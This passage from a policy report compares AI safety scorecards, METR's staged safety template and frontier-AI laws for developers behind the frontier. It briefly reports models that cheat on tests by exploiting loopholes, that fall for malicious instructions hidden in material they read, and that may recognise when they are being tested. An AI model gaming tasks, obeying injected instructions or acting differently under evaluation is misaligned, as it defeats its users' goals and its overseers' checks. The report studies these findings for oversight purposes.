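The scores for risk treatment follow the same pattern. The best score for security, where AI firms can borrow from the rest of the computer industry, was 74%. The best for safeguards against misuse was 40%, and the best for protection against loss of control was 30%.

A less encouraging explanation is that governance may score well because it is easy to write down. Naver earned 90% for giving final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee, but an outsider can't tell whether either has ever refused a release. The security scores are some evidence against this explanation, since Amazon was describing systems it already runs. Both explanations are probably partly right. Under either, a firm can set up formal governance early, but only the first explanation gives any reason to expect that governance to work.

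Readers can also use the scores to compare the leaders in capability with the followers. Stelling and colleagues count Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as the five leaders at the time.

| Median score | Five leaders | Seven other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16% | 21% |
| Risk analysis | 21% | 13% |

The firms trailing the frontier wrote governance provisions at least as good as the typical leader's, but they were well behind on risk analysis. This fits the earlier suggestion to first decide who has authority and set detailed thresholds later.

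Firms outside the five leaders also had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. NVIDIA, for example, scored 75% for its emergency procedures because it promises regular safety drills, which give an incident team practice when there are no incidents. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from these firms, or that firms with weaker models may find it easy to make ambitious promises because nobody presses them to carry them out. Promising to delay a valuable release is easier for a firm that has never had to do it.

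Some of the missing measures would cost very little. Eight of the twelve companies scored 0% for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. Lack of money can't be the reason at Amazon or Meta, which scored 0% or close to it on both. A start-up could give the risk officer role to someone who has another job, as long as that job isn't selling the model.

### The AI Safety Index

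The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers evidence up to 3 June. It has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, governance, and information sharing. The institute's staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The graders include Stuart Russell, who coauthored the standard AI textbook, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

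Each expert graded the areas closest to their own field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. SaferAI's published reasons are easier to check. The two scorecards aren't fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, though the experts did their own grading.

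The table compares the latest scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). An A+ is 4.3 points and an F is 0.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Safety framework | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | D- |
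| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere aren't in the index, which focuses on companies with highly ranked models and includes at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. In early December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the summer edition as the latest.

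Public replies from the companies to their grades are hard to find. The closest substitute is the survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not return it, the first time xAI has failed to do so since the index began.

### Meta's rise, xAI's fall and Mistral's last place

Meta was the only company whose score rose, and it moved from sixth place to fourth. The panel credited it with a fuller framework, strong work on how threats might unfold, more testing, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. It criticized Meta for covering chemical and biological risks weakly, not disclosing its thresholds, and giving its board no power over releases. Meta has a reasonable whistleblower policy but enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticizing the company.

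Meta's rise in rank overstates its progress. xAI and Z.ai had been just ahead, but their scores fell, so Meta would have ranked fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10.

xAI dropped from fourth to seventh. Its governance grade fell from D to F and its grade for information sharing from C to D. The panel saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Its most serious finding was that no procedure at xAI connects a breached threshold to a decision about releasing the model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". An "if-then" framework of this kind has an "if" and no "then", so even a perfect evaluation wouldn't trigger any safeguards.

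That finding concerns the policy xAI adopted at the end of 2025. Its replacement took effect almost four weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the panel hasn't judged it. The new policy has no numerical thresholds, so it may not fix the problem. The institute had also added two indicators and one panel member since the winter edition. The new indicators can't explain xAI's fall, because both fall under current harms, where xAI already had an F.

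Mistral, a French company, was new to the latest edition and came last. It had promised in Seoul to publish a framework but hadn't done so, and it performed poorly on safety benchmarks. The panel said Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. That position differs somewhat from the argument for waiting, whose supporters accept that a firm may need a safety process later.

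Some of Mistral's F grades reflect a lack of information. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower at the company. A small firm with sound practices but no published documents would get much the same grade. The benchmark results don't have this weakness, because anyone can run the tests on Mistral's models.

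### How much weight the grades can bear

Both scorecards rely mainly on what companies write, so a score may not reflect what a company does. For example, Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that reviewed safety decisions, while the version SaferAI scored refers only to an "appropriate governance function". SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 12% for governance, below Naver, though the councils may still be meeting. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights.

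Rankings also depend on which evidence a scorecard counts. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The AI Lab Watch scorecard, which counted a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. A firm's rank in any one scorecard therefore means little, but firms behind the leaders score low in all of them.

The graders also start from the view that more process is better. Stelling and colleagues describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark taken from older high-risk industries, so a low score means a framework is unlike a nuclear operator's. They didn't test whether matching a nuclear operator would prevent harm at an AI firm. The institute's panel urged Anthropic to restore its promise to pause, a promise that Karnofsky says had distorted the company's work. The panel may be right about that promise, but it didn't have to weigh the drawbacks of keeping it.

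According to the panel, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped similar pledges, in some cases making them depend on what competitors do. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. Sub-frontier developers that copy these companies' frameworks now will also copy the exceptions.

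Neither scorecard can show that more extensive safety processes make a company safer. SaferAI collected no data on harm. The institute did grade current harms, using safety benchmarks, reported incidents and safeguards such as watermarking, which allows a rough comparison. When the letter grades are converted to points, companies with higher grades for their frameworks also tend to have higher grades for current harms, with a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine companies.

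Almost all of that correlation comes from the three leaders, and among the other six companies it is about 0.1. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework, yet both got a C- for current harms, while Meta and xAI have frameworks and got a D- and an F. Six companies are far too few to prove that frameworks don't help, and Meta will have more incidents than a small firm because its products reach so many people. Frameworks also mostly address catastrophes, which none of these grades measure.

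The scorecards are good evidence that the documented safety processes of firms behind the frontier are thin. The seven firms outside SaferAI's leading five had a median score of 16%. But neither scorecard settles whether firms should build these processes early. Those who favor building early can cite the low scores to show how much remains to be built, while those who favor waiting can reply that these firms have so far waited without an evident disaster.

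Tests of the models themselves are a useful check on the documents. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the institute's grades don't certify how safely a model performs in use. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has since launched a tracker that measures behavior directly. One set of tests measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, which matches the institute's ranking. But Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, although Google DeepMind has a much better grade than xAI.

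On another test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material the model had to read. Google's newest models resisted best, and attacks on one of them succeeded only 2.3% of the time. Attacks on an open model from NVIDIA, the company with the safety drills, succeeded 94.3% of the time. Drills prepare people to respond to an emergency, but they don't make a model harder to fool. A customer choosing a sub-frontier model would learn more from these tests than from the developer's framework, but the tests don't show whether anyone at the firm has the power to stop a release.

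## Staged programs for developers behind the frontier

A firm behind the frontier can start with a few inexpensive tests and one person who can stop a release, then add the rest of a complete safety process as its models improve. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for this that developers can copy and fill in. Legislators also set duties in stages, but based mostly on the computing power a firm uses and its revenue, not on what its models can do.

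### METR's template

METR divides the work into a pre-frontier stage, which begins at once, and a frontier stage. A firm stays in the pre-frontier stage while three things are true:

- Its models score below a general capability threshold on common benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- They score below "pre-hazard thresholds" on benchmarks related to weapons, hacking and AI research.
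- The firm hasn't specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

A model has to score below every threshold on the list, so a high enough programming score ends the stage even if the model knows little biology. METR wants firms to set the thresholds conservatively because simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to dangerous abilities.

The firm names a person or team to run these tests during development and before each release, and it publishes the scores. The team also uses earlier models to estimate how much computing power a new one would need to cross each threshold, and regularly forecasts for the chief executive when that may happen. Every three to six months, it reviews the scores and forecasts with an outside auditor. When a model crosses a threshold, the team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the firm, and the frontier stage begins immediately.

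In the frontier stage, evaluators fully elicit the model's capabilities at least every six months, and whenever the firm trains a model with four times the effective computing power of the last one tested. A committee and an outside organization then decide which dangers they can rule out. If they can't rule one out, the firm has to add safeguards against it, and stop developing and deploying frontier models until those safeguards are ready. Before the firm trains a much larger model, a third party must also approve a safety case arguing that the new model won't cross a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. An outside organization audits the firm's compliance every year.

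METR calls many of the template's details illustrative and warns that the frontier stage may be too weak for the leading developers. It is also hard to find a developer that publicly says it uses the template, so there is no record of how well it works.

The template's weakest point is security, which it leaves until the frontier stage. If a firm can't confirm within four weeks of starting the full tests that its security matches its model's abilities, it has to halt frontier development. For a model that could help with biological weapons, its security must stop most criminal gangs and the firm's own insiders from stealing the weights. RAND's researchers thought even the urgent security steps would take about a year. A firm that had done nothing about security in the pre-frontier stage would therefore face a halt of many months, and its managers would be strongly tempted to change the rule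 instead.

### A worked example

ProtocolQA, one of METR's suggested benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory procedures. Human experts score 79%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from May 2024, scored 57.4%, and o1-preview, from September 2024, scored 73.1%. METR lets the firm choose the threshold but recommends setting it well below all of these scores.

Suppose a firm sets its threshold at 50%. Its last three models scored 32%, 38% and 44%, and each used four times as much computing power as the one before. If the pattern holds, the next model will reach 50%. If the firm trains a new model every eight months, the chief executive gets about eight months' notice.

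A model that scores 50% is probably not dangerous, and the gap between 50% and the experts' 79% gives the firm more time. But OpenAI's models gained almost 16 points in the four months between GPT-4o and o1-preview. At that rate, a firm's models would close the gap in a little over seven months. Together, the forecast and the gap would give the firm about 15 months' notice, slightly less than the 17 months that made waiting worthwhile in the earlier example.

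The forecast could also fail, leaving the firm with only the seven months. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, and a forecast based only on computing power would probably have missed much of its improvement.

### Why the example thresholds are out of date

METR based its example levels on the best models of early 2024. In December 2026, a firm would have to trail the leaders by nearly three years to stay below those levels. The frontier moved quickly. In the template's reference scores, OpenAI's o1, released later in 2024, beat GPT-4o on all three tests that list both models. On BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory protocols, o1 scored 33% and GPT-4o 20%, while the average expert scored 38.4%. DeepSeek soon claimed to have matched o1 with R1.

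A firm can therefore trail the leaders by a year or two and still be past the early-2024 levels. If it copied METR's example today, it would start in the frontier stage, and the less demanding first stage would help almost no one.

One way to keep a general capability threshold current is to raise it as the leading models improve. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use a moving definition that counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. They recommend a basic level of outside audit for all frontier developers and a more thorough level, with more access to confidential information, for those closest to the best. A moving definition doesn't go out of date, but it could exempt a dangerous model just because newer ones are better.

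METR allows light tests because the firm's models are far behind both the leaders' models and any hazardous ones. In 2025, being behind the leaders stopped being enough to justify light tests, because leading developers could no longer rule out that their models might help someone make a biological weapon. A firm could therefore raise its general threshold to the level of the models that came just before Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and leave it there. With that threshold, a firm roughly 19 months or more behind the leaders in December 2026 would still be in the pre-frontier stage. The pre-hazard thresholds don't need to rise at all, because a firm can base them on the performance of human experts, which doesn't improve with each model release.

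### How the law scales duties

All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European Union's thresholds are lower and depend only on computing power, though officials can make exceptions.

| Rule | Who has lighter duties | Who has fuller duties | Status in early December 2026 |
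|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models above about 10²³ | Developers of models above 10²⁵, or that officials designate | Duties since August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
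| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Registration from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 |

In California, New York and Illinois, smaller frontier developers have to publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but only large ones need a safety framework. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Fines there can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

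Illinois goes furthest. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require a yearly independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must assess whether the firm has appointed and empowered senior staff to carry out its framework. Neither scorecard checked this as directly.

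In Europe, the lighter duties cover technical documentation and copyright. The fuller duties under the code include evaluating models, protecting them from outside attackers and insiders, and reporting serious incidents within two to 15 days (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Under the AI Act, reporting commitments in the code should reflect differences in firms' size and capacity. For a follower, the more useful allowance is that a signatory doesn't have to hire an outside evaluator if its new model is similarly safe to an existing one or safer. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the same applies if the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator.

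The difference between the American and European thresholds matters a great deal to firms behind the frontier. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The count above 10²⁶ is too low, since Anthropic has published a compliance framework for California's law and none of the three models is Anthropic's. But most sub-frontier developers probably fall below the American threshold, and many are above the European one.

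Computing power and revenue are poor measures of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds as a compromise between what ought to trigger scrutiny and what officials can measure. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos to list four ways to reach frontier abilities with less training compute than the legal threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or letting the finished model do more computing each time it answers. The paper concludes that training-compute thresholds are useful for a first screening but insufficient by themselves.

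California's legislators chose to wait before regulating small firms. In the text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they wrote that they wanted to track the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that those companies' models might pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, to keep them aimed at well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the frontier moves up, the review could exempt more firms, and nobody has the job of looking for dangerous models behind the frontier.

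None of these rules gives a firm lighter duties, smaller fines or more time for building its safety process early. The closest thing to a reward is the European allowance for similar models, since a firm that has thoroughly assessed one model should find it easier to show that the next is as safe. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Publishing ambitious promises early may be a disadvantage, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. But the developer may change the framework if it explains why within 30 days.

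The laws also give newcomers little time to comply. Because the revenue test uses the previous calendar year, a firm that passes $500 million in November counts as large on 1 January. From 2028, Illinois will give the firm 90 days before the audit requirement applies, but no extra time to write and implement a framework. A firm that started only then could produce the documents, but the evidence on lead times suggests that little of what they described would be in place.

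### Which parts to build first

METR's template starts with tests and a responsible person. Ranking the parts by how long they take, how much of the early work will still apply later, and how quickly that work becomes outdated gives nearly the same order, but puts basic security earlier.

| Part | Time to build | Early work that still fits later | Loss when unused | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
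| Decision rights and reporting lines | A day to create, much longer to earn respect | Nearly all | Slow on paper, faster in practice | Now |
| Basic security | About a year | Most | Slow for equipment, faster for habits | Now |
| General evaluation skill | At least a year, judging by Anthropic's first | Perhaps half | About 40% a year, by Lockheed's figures | Now, with two or three people |
| Tests and safeguards for a particular threat | 7 to 20 months at Anthropic | Little for tests, more for filters | Fast | When a leader adds similar safeguards, or a forecast shows a crossing within the time needed to build them |

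Decision rights come first because they require almost no resources and apply to any danger. Anthropic kept its responsible officer and its channel for reporting breaches when it discarded much else. Other firms also seem to find this part the easiest to agree on. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites METR's finding that all 12 published safety policies include some accountability mechanism, while only nine include capability thresholds. A start-up can name someone with the power to stop a release and give its evaluators a direct line to the chief executive and the board.

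Basic security ranks above evaluation because less of it goes to waste. A firm that restricts access to its weights will still need that control for its next model. The ranking is less certain for developers that publish their weights, because they need less security and could spend the money on evaluators instead.

General evaluation skill fades fastest of the three parts a firm should start now, so the firm should start small and keep practicing. Two people who test every new model and do regular exercises in finding abilities planted in a model will probably stay in better practice than a team of eight with nothing to do. They can also run a yearly incident drill, since a full response team would be idle.

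It is harder to decide when to start threat-specific work. Suppose, using the invented costs from the earlier worked example, that this work accounts for $0.3 million of the $0.5 million monthly cost and would prevent $4 million of the $10 million monthly loss. If it takes 20 months, the firm should start now as long as more than about 23% of the early work will still fit. If it takes seven months, the threshold is about 64%. The other three parts would cost $0.2 million a month and prevent $6 million of the loss, so they are worth starting now even if they take only 12 months and only 20% of the early work fits.

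Filters for biological weapons may well pass the 23% test, because the danger is well understood and Anthropic kept its own filters, but benchmarks probably don't, because they become less useful as models improve. As METR's third condition implies, a firm that trains on biological data should start work on both now, whatever its models score on general tests.

### When triggers get missed or moved

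Supporters of building everything early can object that a staged program relies on someone to notice a trigger and act on it. Models may recognize that they are being tested, or improve sharply between tests. Results can be ambiguous, as Anthropic found with its thresholds. The people who run the program can also change the trigger. Under METR's template, a committee can change the firm's threshold scores with two weeks' notice. A firm whose latest model scored 49% on ProtocolQA could raise its threshold from 50% to 55% and publish a note about it.

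Legislators also change the triggers. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, lawmakers responded to opposition by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluding models below the computing threshold, and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. In New York, according to CSIS, lawmakers dropped a provision for distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's answers and can be cheap and capable.

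The objection applies at least as strongly to waiting. A firm that plans to build its process "when the models require it" also relies on a trigger, but nobody has written it down or is responsible for watching it. If the threshold is written down, moving it can at least embarrass the firm.

Staging is also less fragile if the parts that take longest to build don't depend on a trigger. If a firm that already has decision rights, basic security and a few experienced evaluators misses a trigger, it adds its filters late. A firm without them would have to hire the people first, and might not realize it had missed the trigger.

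For the remaining parts, a firm can use triggers it doesn't control, such as a leading developer's new safeguards or a calendar date like the FAA's for charter operators. It could also require the outside auditor's consent before raising a threshold, which METR's template doesn't require. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* warns that differences between firms' thresholds can lead to a race to the bottom. A threshold shared by several firms would also be harder for one of them to raise quietly.

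Test results should also expire. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for example after a major update to the model. A firm could apply the same rule to its own tests and treat a model without a current result as if it had crossed the threshold. Skipping a test would then trigger the fuller measures instead of postponing them. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a checkbox exercise, as they would if auditors only confirmed that the tests had a recent date.

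The risk that a firm's leaders will evade a staged program is no reason to prefer building every safety process at once. No rule will stop leaders who are determined to get around it, and those who would quietly raise a threshold would probably also overrule a fully staffed safety committee.

The size of the step between stages matters more. Under METR's template, one benchmark score can take a firm from a few cheap tests to outside review, safety cases and possible halts, which gives everyone a reason to hope for a lower score. A firm could add a smaller step in between, such as two weeks of closer testing and a written decision by the person who can stop the release. If the firm set the threshold for that step just above its current model's score, its models would probably cross it within a year, and staff would learn how to respond while mistakes would still do little harm.
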